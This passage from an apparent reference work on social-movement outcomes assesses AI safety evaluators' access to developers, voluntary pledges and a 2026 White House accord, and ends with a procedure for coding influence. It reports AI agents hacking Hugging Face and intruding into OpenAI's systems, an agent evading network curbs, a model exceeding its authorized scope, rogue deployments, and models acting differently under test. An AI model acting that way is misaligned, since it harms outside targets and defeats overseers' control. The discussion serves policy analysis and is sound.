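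Whether METR is a challenger is debatable. It has no members to mobilize, and much of its work is measurement that a developer might want anyway. But it also quietly campaigns for companies to change what they do. It publishes advice on what they should disclose, and its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on incidents involving AI agents. A coder who includes METR on these grounds should treat the public as its beneficiary. Laptops and office space for METR's staff are then signs of acceptance, and they benefit the public only if the staff find something that makes a developer more careful.

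Inclusion is harder to judge. Amenta and colleagues do not count an official toward inclusion merely because she belongs to the group that a challenger hopes to help. When the danger is a global catastrophe, that group is everyone, so under their rule only officials with a record of work in the safety movement count.

Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR came, before the US government made him head of AI safety at its new institute in 2024. His appointment shows that the government valued his knowledge, and it probably gave safety researchers a better hearing. But it was not inclusion in Gamson's sense, because no safety group sent him to the institute and none could instruct or recall him.

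The same goes for a researcher who leaves a safety nonprofit to work for a developer, like the riders' analyst who takes a job at the transit authority. A confidentiality agreement may prevent her from telling her former colleagues what she learns. A METR employee who works at a developer's office is nearer to inclusion, because METR pays her, can withdraw her and can publish under its own name. But she is there to examine the developer's decisions and has no vote on them.

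### A pledge that Anthropic could rewrite

Evaluators' ideas have influenced developers even when the evaluators had no formal seat. In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the components of a "responsible scaling policy", an early form of safety framework, and explained why it thought such policies could reduce catastrophic risks. Anthropic published a policy of this kind the same month and pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. If METR's work helped bring that about, the pledge was one of the largest concessions any evaluator could claim.

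Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the most powerful models will come from less careful companies, and the pause may protect nobody.

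Even so, the episode shows why the original pledge was not binding. It limited Anthropic on paper, and outsiders could read it and complain about a breach, but Anthropic could waive it without the agreement of a court, a regulator or an evaluator. A company has the strongest reason to rewrite such a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is when the public needs it. California's SB 53, already in force by then, did not prevent the change.

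An evaluator who only checks whether a company complies with its own policy cannot prevent the company from weakening that policy. If METR audited Anthropic against Anthropic's policy every January, it would apply a policy with the pledge to pause in 2026 and one without it in 2027. Anthropic could pass both audits despite promising less in the second. METR could warn readers that the standard had dropped if it controlled its own report.

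### The August report on the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluators had received. The companies let METR test internal models and read evidence about their controls. Each company got a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says none had editorial control.

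In a report published in May, METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run outside the company's control. METR expected such deployments to become harder to stop in the following months. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July. The attack did not exactly match METR's scenario, and OpenAI may have acted on its private report in ways we can't see. Still, METR had good access and gave a timely warning about agents escaping control, but the warning did not prevent the attack.

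OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The company did not pay for the work, but it gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what its agents had done and enough computing capacity to analyze them quickly.

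OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the team to look only at July 7 to July 13. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation, and its plans to prevent another attack. The team could therefore explain what the agents had done in that week, but not whether OpenAI had responded well or whether its repairs would work.

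The investigators could always describe their scope and conditions in the report, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The investigators stated that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone after receiving the company's comments. These revisions may have made the report more accurate, but readers cannot compare the drafts.

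Six days was very little time for so much material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that Congress might have to require it.

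Even identifying which organizations took part is not simple. METR's edition of the report calls Greenblatt a Redwood employee "contracting with METR", while Redwood's edition calls him its chief scientist. Ajeya Cotra took part as a METR employee and then wrote about the attack on her own blog, Planned Obsolescence. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she states that her opinions do not represent her employer or the other investigators. A coder should count the joint report as the work of METR and Redwood, and the blog post as Cotra's alone.

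The public learned a great deal from the METR and Redwood report. It ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own, and established that about 700 of some 1,200 agents on an unauthorized message board had joined the attack. Whether the investigation changed OpenAI's conduct is much harder to show. On August 18, eight days before the report came out, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI resumed its largest planned training run two days after the report came out.

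The investigators had been working since late July, so they may have influenced the pause privately. But OpenAI's own findings, bad publicity and the prospect of lawsuits would explain the pause even if the investigators had no influence. Crediting them would require more specific evidence, such as a memo showing that OpenAI adopted a safeguard because one of them had asked for it.

The visible change afterwards was in the kind of work outsiders did at OpenAI. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one of Redwood's tried to defeat the company's system for monitoring its agents. They found new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic in March. The OpenAI exercise was a real improvement on six days of reconstructing a past failure, although finding the vulnerabilities does not show that OpenAI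 fixed them.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. For years, safety groups had wanted developers to make this sort of decision. It also meant giving up sales that OpenAI had expected to begin within weeks.

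The reported evidence came from inside OpenAI. METR's list of publications up to November 5 includes evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 but none of GPT-6.1 Astra. METR or a government institute may have warned OpenAI privately, but there is no public evidence of this. Outsiders could also have contributed indirectly by helping to develop tests that OpenAI's staff used.

Internal tests show what OpenAI knew but don't fully explain why it acted. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run had slipped past network restrictions earlier that month. California had also just subpoenaed the company over the July attack. If OpenAI had released a model that it knew exceeded its instructions, and the model had then broken into someone's servers, the test results would have been strong evidence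 for a plaintiff. Without the recent incident and the subpoena, OpenAI might have made a different decision based on the same results.

The public was safer while OpenAI withheld the model, whatever its reason. But this was a single decision, the lowest level on Amenta and Young's scale of collective goods. OpenAI could release the model as soon as it was satisfied and apply a different standard to the next one.

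### The case for access without a veto

Many evaluators accept that they cannot block a release because they think early access would still be worth having. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Developers use new models internally for months before launch, and the danger depends partly on how well they monitor those models. A model may also recognize a test and behave differently. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, concludes that evaluators have to work inside the company throughout development. A launch veto would not have helped Hugging Face, because the break-in happened during a test.

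Evaluators can also set standards that others use. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also wanted evaluators to have roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same question would have. No developer has to agree to this, but anyone can now compare a company's terms with METR's proposal. OpenAI did so the next month, when it acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment at OpenAI would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

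*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish all its safety evidence, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can read that evidence and publish a conclusion. A company may trust an evaluator with more evidence if the evaluator can't overrule it, and employees may speak more freely when one awkward remark can't lead to a cancelled launch.

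A made-up example illustrates that bargain. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious flaw. Evaluators with full access but no veto find half of such flaws, and the company delays the release in 40% of the cases they find. Their chance of preventing a dangerous release is then 4% (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4). With the same access and a veto, their chance would be 10%. But if the company responded to the veto by restricting access so much that they found only 15% of the flaws, their chance would fall to 3%. In this example, the veto improves their chance only if they can still find more than 20% of the flaws.

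The argument is weaker than it looks because the company chooses the 40%. If competition increases and the company delays in only one case out of ten, access without a veto prevents a dangerous release just 1% of the time. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without further tools. She wants measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to outsiders, and a duty to fix the problems evaluators find.

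Companies also choose their evaluators, so an organization that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful in its first report, even if nobody asks it to be. A law that made access compulsory could remove both this problem and the trade-off between access and a veto. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports it.

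### From the September pledges to the autumn agreements

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify whether the companies kept their safety commitments. He promised that Anthropic would do so, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Evaluators had already been asking for something similar. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a METR proposal from July for investigations that might take weeks or months and look at the training behind an agent's misbehavior.

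METR can therefore claim some credit for the content of the pledges, but the attack had more influence on their timing. It had frightened the public and brought legal trouble and calls for regulation. Amodei's announcement also put pressure on Altman, since OpenAI would have looked worse if only its main competitor had let outside evaluators in.

The companies were less generous once they had to write the terms. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites an earlier Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment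 teams.

Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, says the company compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing permanent examiners in large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for an agency that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot remove them.

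OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also set out rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The table compares the main arrangements at the two companies. It includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit; Transluce, which studies AI behavior; and Goodfire, a company that analyzes what happens inside models.

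| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
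| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase, with access that OpenAI has to agree to |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could work covertly against their developers | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers |
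| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo's team of six can publicly explain the limits on its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo regards this as essential. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the other terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

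If an engineer who is not on OpenAI's approved list wants to tell Apollo about a skipped test, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. OpenAI's lawyers may have good reasons for this rule, but it will discourage the employees with the most to say from talking to Apollo.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

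Evaluators also differ in how they are funded. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's work is more like contract work for OpenAI than an assessment of it. That work could still make models safer, but it should count as weaker evidence that an outsider has checked OpenAI.

By the start of December, Anthropic had largely kept its September pledge, but for one evaluator and with three exceptions to what that evaluator may see. OpenAI had only partly kept Altman's promise. METR had published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report by November 5, but it listed both as external reviews rather than as results from the embedded team. Counting from OpenAI's announcement, Transluce's six-week pilot would end in late December and Apollo's four-month pilot in March 2027, so it was too early to tell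 from either pilot whether an embarrassing finding would change what OpenAI does.

California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced the agreements, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI as acting under political pressure. The lawsuit did not prompt the agreements, since Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated November 13, before the suit, but the state had already been investigating for weeks. OpenAI linked the program to the White House accord it had signed in September but, as Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

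## The White House AI accord of September 2026

The accord that OpenAI cited in November is a one-page statement of how AI companies should check their own models. President Trump signed it at the White House on September 29, 2026, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. It is titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The title uses "super intelligence" because Trump had told federal agencies that day to write that instead of "artificial intelligence". He posted the text on his social network, Truth Social. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions a second page of signatures.

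The signing came two months after the Hugging Face attack became public and five weeks before the midterm elections. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* cites a September survey in which three-quarters of Americans said AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked for government rules, while Trump wanted the companies to police themselves.

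### The four layers

The signatories set out four "layers of controls and audits". This table follows the wording in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

| Layer | What each company should do | Who chooses the people | Who gets the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | The company | The board committee |
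| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | The company | The board committee |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Not stated, so presumably the company | The board committee |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other three layers and ensure that someone fixes any problems | The company | Not stated |

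None of the layers has a deadline, and the accord doesn't penalize companies that ignore them. *Trump's AI Accord*, in the National Law Review, adds that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence and no testing methods, and doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

Suppose an auditor finds that a new model can switch off its own monitoring. The board committee should get the auditor's report and make sure the company fixes the fault. But the company does not have to hold back the model in the meantime, and if the chief executive refuses to act, the committee does not have to tell anyone outside the company. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency. Then at least someone the company does not employ would see the finding.

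A company could keep to much of the accord without changing what it already does. Five of the six companies, all except xAI, had signed voluntary commitments with the Biden administration in 2023 that included testing by outside experts. In 2024, OpenAI's board gave a safety committee the authority to delay releases. Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence* reports that when Pichai announced he had signed the accord, he pointed to Google's testing of its products before they go on sale.

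### "Believe", "should" and "will"

The accord's signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. Connor Martin used to help negotiate agreements with companies as deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he thinks any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because they make a statement impossible to prove false. A chief executive who never hired an auditor could still truthfully say he believes his company should have one.

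Some news reports made the accord sound more binding than it is. The Tribune, for example, said that companies "must" set up the second layer and that the document "mandates" all four.

Martin found the word "will" in only one commitment, the companies' promise that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Earlier that month, Amodei had asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that AI companies could work together on safety. Without a waiver, competitors who agreed to slow down could be sued for restricting competition. Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly signal that federal antitrust officials would not enforce these restrictions, though he considers this unclear. If he is right, the accord's most definite promise also gives the companies something they had asked for.

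The last sentence of the accord, however, uses stronger language than "should". The signatories call the controls and audits critical, whether or not the law requires them, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Most readers would take that as a promise. It is a weak promise because it has no date, so a company that has done nothing can still claim to be committed.

### Four tests from foreign-investment agreements

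CFIUS can allow a risky purchase if the companies sign an agreement that reduces the danger to national security. By law, such an agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin proposes judging the accord by the same criteria and concludes that the accord leaves others to create those conditions.

The accord does best on effectiveness, meaning whether it would reduce the risk if everyone kept to it. The first layer covers the behavior that caused the Hugging Face attack, and a company with good controls against hacking would be less likely to cause another. But as Luiza Jarovsky, an expert on AI governance, points out in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the text does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or explain how to measure them. A company that monitors everything its agents do and one that monitors a twentieth of it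 could both call their controls robust. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, noticed that the accord also doesn't include slowing development, which Amodei had called for two weeks earlier.

Some layers are easier to verify than others. A company can prove it has a board committee by naming the directors. Only someone with access to its systems can judge whether its controls work, and the company may keep that person's conclusions private. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight (Wheeler 2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). The auditor may therefore verify only what the company asks it to check.

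Monitoring means continuing to check after the first inspection. CFIUS agreements commonly require regular reports to government agencies, and some require a government-approved outside monitor. The accord does not make any agency responsible for monitoring or specify how often an auditor should return. A company that commissioned one audit in 2027 and none afterwards could argue that it had kept its promise.

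Enforcement is the accord's weakest point. In 2024, CFIUS announced that T-Mobile would pay $60 million for breaching an agreement tied to its purchase of Sprint. CFIUS also has leverage before a company signs such an agreement, because it can recommend that the president block the purchase. The six AI companies did not need Trump's approval to keep training models, so he had much less to bargain with.

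Martin doubts that the companies will change course while their commercial incentives stay the same. He argues that shifting money from capabilities to safety makes business sense only if the next dollar spent on safety earns as much. He cites a leaked filing showing that Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company in that position may sincerely want to be careful and still find it hard to give up several weeks of sales.

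The accord is therefore not a binding constraint. Any signatory can drop its commitment without asking the others, and outsiders may never find out.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce it?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more optimistic. It considers the companies' duties "explicit and clear" and argues that because the promise is public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to punish companies that break it. It also likes that companies can choose an auditor without a government license, which could let auditing methods keep up with the technology.

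The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. It would have to prove that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead customers who interpreted it reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what customers bought or did. It would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.

If the FTC took action against a signatory that still had no outside auditor at the end of 2027, it would probably rely on the words "committed to doing this". The company's lawyers would reply that the accord set no date and that its main sentence only expressed a belief. They could also quote House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting and, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), described the accord as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. I think the company would have the better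 argument in the first year or two, but its argument would be much weaker after five years without an auditor.

The FTC would have less trouble showing that the promise was material. The signatories present the four layers as a way to give customers confidence in the technology. If a hospital chose a company's model partly because it expected an outsider to check the controls, that would be good evidence that the promise affected customers' choices.

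The FTC would find it harder to pursue a company that has an auditor but poor controls, because it would have to establish what a reasonable customer understands by "robust". The easiest case would be against a company that claimed to have passed an audit that never took place, but the FTC could bring that case without the accord. The accord mainly helps against a company that signed it, did nothing and then kept quiet.

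Even a successful case might cost the company little at first. A first deception case usually ends in an order to stop the practice, and large fines become possible if the company breaks that order. For example, the FTC finalized an order against Facebook in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. Seven years is a long wait for a penalty when AI companies replace their models every few months. A safety group also could not bring the case itself, because private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act.

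The prospect of enforcement may also discourage clear promises, because a lawyer who expects the FTC to hold a company to its word has good reason to write "should" instead of "will". If so, the threat of enforcement works best against companies that have already made specific promises, such as those that published the terms on which evaluators may work and report.

The accord might also matter in court in two other ways. Cato suggests that audits could help judges tell a reckless company from one that had an unforeseeable accident, and that courts might eventually treat the four layers as standard practice, even for a company that never signed. Both would help mainly after something had gone wrong. Safety advocates raised the same objection when David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that existing security laws would punish negligent companies.

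Cato mainly worries that the government has too much freedom to act. The accord does not specify who decides whether controls are robust, nor whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution. An administration that disliked a company could use the accord as a pretext for punishing it. This is consistent with Martin's criticism, because a vague agreement can be too weak to constrain a company the president favors and still be useful against one he does not.

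### Who took part

No independent safety group signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names guests who did not sign, including Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two executives from Palantir. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) describes a gathering of senior officials and more than a dozen technology leaders, with campaigners criticizing the result from outside. Neither article mentions a guest from a safety group, but neither gives a complete guest list.

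Amodei's signature is not evidence that the White House accepted the safety groups. He shares many of their concerns and has argued for some of the same measures, but he signed as the head of a company whose conduct they want to change. A safety group may also have advised one of the companies privately beforehand, but that would be consultation by the company, and the White House might not have known about it.

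Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but named no members. A seat for someone chosen by a safety group would be a clear sign of acceptance. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The accord gives Clayton no authority over the signatories.

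### What the signatories have done since

Anthropic and OpenAI have made the most visible progress on the third layer, by admitting embedded evaluators in the autumn. METR, which has a broad assignment at Anthropic, comes fairly close to assessing whether the company's controls work as intended, while the evaluators at OpenAI have narrower assignments.

The accord probably did little to bring about either arrangement, because both companies had promised embedded evaluators 17 days before the signing. OpenAI may have cited the accord in November only because it was convenient.

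Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI are harder to judge because nobody is responsible for recording whether they have kept their word. Each could settle much of the doubt by naming its auditor and the directors on its committee, and by publishing the date of the first audit. All six companies could also publish any standards that come out of their regular meetings. Without such details, outsiders have little way to tell a company that has carried out all four layers from one that has carried out none.

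### Preemption, collapse or neither

If the White House is the antagonist, the accord is at most a possible case of preemption, Gamson's term for gains without acceptance. Safety groups had sought independent audits for years, and the government endorsed audits without giving those groups a recognized part in the decision. But audits benefit the public only if companies fix the problems auditors find, and by December 2026 nobody had shown that the accord had led to any such fix.

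Collapse would also be the wrong code for now. Safety groups are still campaigning, and a little over two months is too short a time to conclude that the accord will produce nothing, so the outcome is best left open.

The code also depends on who is treated as the antagonist, as it did for the Townsend movement. If METR is the challenger and Anthropic the antagonist, audits would count toward a full response if they led to real repairs, and eventually as co-optation if they changed nothing.

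The accord could also affect whether safety groups win anything later. Marcus reads it as an agreement among the companies "not to be regulated". Speaker Johnson has called for voluntary commitments, while other members of Congress propose mandatory safeguards. Opponents of mandatory safeguards can now argue that the companies have already acted. But supporters can quote the signatories' own statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress takes up a bill that would make the third layer compulsory, the companies' lobbying on it will be better evidence of their intentions than their signatures.

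## A coding procedure for a seat at the table

The codes for the White House accord, the Townsend movement and the mediation centers depended on whom a coder treated as the target, which demands she counted or how long she waited. Two coders are likely to make these choices the same way only if they agree on rules before looking at the results. The seven steps below are this reference's own synthesis of the definitions and criticisms in the earlier sections, not an established research instrument.

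### The seven steps

1. Name the group, the target whose conduct it wants to change, and the people who are meant to benefit. If there are two plausible targets, code each one separately.
2. Copy out the group's written demands from before the seat began, and rank them by how much they mattered to the group at the time.
3. Record the strongest sign of acceptance that a document supports (consultation, negotiation, formal recognition or inclusion), who granted it, and what the group gave up to get it.
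4. List every change in what the target has to do, including any obligations it has dropped.
5. Ask four questions about each change. Does it limit what the target would otherwise do? Is the target unable to waive it alone? Could someone detect a breach? Does a breach carry a penalty?
6. Judge whether the seat helped to bring about each change, and record the answer as "shown", "plausible" or "not shown".
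7. Give a verdict on a date chosen at the start, and review it on a later date chosen at the same time.

Demands can be hard to record because a group may publicly ask for more than it hopes to get, as a union seeking a raise does in an example from *Activists and activism success* (Rye, 2024). Suppose the union asks for 10% and settles for 6%. A coder who has only the union's leaflets will record a shortfall, while one who finds minutes in which the officers agreed to accept 5% will record a victory. If the minutes were written before the group got its seat, the coder should use them and note the public demand beside them.

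Rye ran a workshop with grassroots activists in Liverpool and argues that activists should help define success rather than leave it to scholars and the authorities. They can do so by ranking their group's demands. They have to do this before the group gains a seat, because officers who already have one will be tempted to put whatever they have won at the top.

The four questions in step 5 resemble the tests for foreign-investment agreements, but they add one about whether the target can waive the requirement. A change counts as a binding constraint only if it passes all four. Coders should apply the questions to each duty in a law rather than to the law as a whole. Under California's SB 53, for example, the duty to publish a safety report by the day of a model's release passes all four, but the standards in a developer's own safety framework fail the waiver question because the developer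 can rewrite them.

After step 5, coders give each case two codes, based on different definitions of new advantages. Under the first, any policy change the group sought counts, whether in the target's own rules or in the law that governs it. Under the second, only a binding constraint counts. A single decision, such as OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, doesn't count as a policy change, but coders should still list it.

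### Three ways to test attribution

Coders record attribution separately because Gamson's definition of new advantages doesn't require it. They can look for it by comparing drafts, comparing venues, or tracing how the target reached its decision.

To compare drafts, a coder needs a version from before the group saw it, the group's comments, and the version that followed. If the positions lie on a scale, she can measure how far the target moved. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, describes a study of 15 European Commission proposals by Schneider and Baltz, who used this formula:

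influence = |group's ideal − first position| − |group's ideal − final position|

Suppose the riders' association wants buses until 4 a.m., the authority's first draft ends service at midnight, and the final plan ends it at 2 a.m. The distance has fallen from four hours to two, so the authority has moved two hours toward the association.

This method can mislead because the first draft may not show what the target originally intended. Dür points out that the European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react before it proposes any reform of agricultural policy. A lobby that powerful could have a lot of influence without changing the published draft. The method can also overstate a group's influence. A transit director who expects to bargain may propose midnight when he is happy with 2 a.m., and the association will then get credit for two hours that he was always going to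 give it. Other people also comment on drafts, so the coder has to check whether anyone else asked for the same change.

To compare venues, the coder finds a similar target that gave the group no seat. If the authority with the association on its board goes from ten night routes to 16, while a neighboring authority without such a seat goes from ten to 14, the coder can attribute about two of the six added routes to the seat. The comparison depends on how well the two authorities match, and officials' reasons for admitting a group can distort it, as they can for homeless groups and city boards.

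Targets also copy each other. Sam Altman promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI on the same day that Dario Amodei promised them at Anthropic. A coder who used OpenAI as the comparison for Anthropic would find no difference between them and might conclude that Anthropic's dealings with evaluators had achieved nothing, even though those dealings may have changed both companies. A coder can reduce this problem by comparing venues that have little contact with each other, but few AI developers fit that description.

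Process tracing looks inside a single case and checks each link in the claimed chain of causes. For a seat, the chain might be that the group raised an objection, the person drafting the plan read it, the plan changed afterwards, and the people who approved it accepted the new version. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the evidence into four tests according to what it can prove:

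| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Example for the riders' association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | The director spoke warmly of the association that month |
| Hoop | Still possible | Ruled out | The association raised the point before the plan changed |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat less likely | A memo says the director moved a stop because the association objected |
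| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and rival explanations ruled out | Ruled out | The memo also records that nobody else had asked and that the budget favored the old stop |

Evidence good enough for the last row is rarely available in evaluations, according to BetterEvaluation, a guide for people who assess programs.

In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends newer methods that use probabilities to treat these differences as matters of degree. Suppose a coder initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the seat caused a change. If it did, there is a 20% chance that a memo saying so has survived, and if it didn't, there is a 1% chance that a misleading memo like that exists. Finding the memo raises her estimate to about 90%. Failing to find it lowers the estimate only to about 26%, because the memo would probably be missing even if the seat had caused the change.

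For a hoop test, suppose there is a 95% chance that the minutes show the association raising the point first if its seat caused the change, and a 50% chance if it did not. An initial estimate of 30% that the seat caused the change then rises to only about 45% if the minutes show this, but falls to about 4% if they don't. Coders should therefore check the minutes before they spend weeks searching for a memo.

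The main weakness of process tracing is missing evidence. Dür warns that researchers who apply the method too strictly may treat a gap in the sources as proof that a group had no influence. Interviews fill some of the gaps, but lobbyists tend to exaggerate their impact, officials tend to deny that anyone influenced them, and both remember events as neater than they were. Process tracing also needs a list of rival explanations, and more than one may be correct. For example, the association's seat and a newspaper story about the hospital cleaner could both have helped to bring back the bus.

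Dür concludes that process tracing tends to underestimate influence, while comparing a group's preferences with the outcome tends to overestimate it. He therefore recommends combining methods, but admits that it is unclear what to do when they disagree. In this procedure, a coder records "shown" when at least two methods support a claim of influence and a search for rival explanations hasn't undermined it. If one method supports the claim and the others are inconclusive, she records "plausible". If none supports it, she records "not shown", which doesn't mean the seat had no effect.

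### Prevented harms, secret influence and partial gains

Giugni reports a distinction by Hanspeter Kriesi that is useful for groups that mainly want to stop something. Proactive effects bring new advantages, while reactive effects prevent new disadvantages.

Recording a reactive effect requires a baseline. Lobbying researchers use one called the reversion point, the situation that continues or returns if nobody agrees on anything new. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) finds that taking the reversion point into account changes judgments of success, but that the exact way of doing so makes little difference. When a group prevents a harm, the baseline may be the target's own plan. If the transit authority plans to cut three morning routes and cuts only one after the association objects, the record should show that riders are one route worse off than before and two routes better off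 than under the plan.

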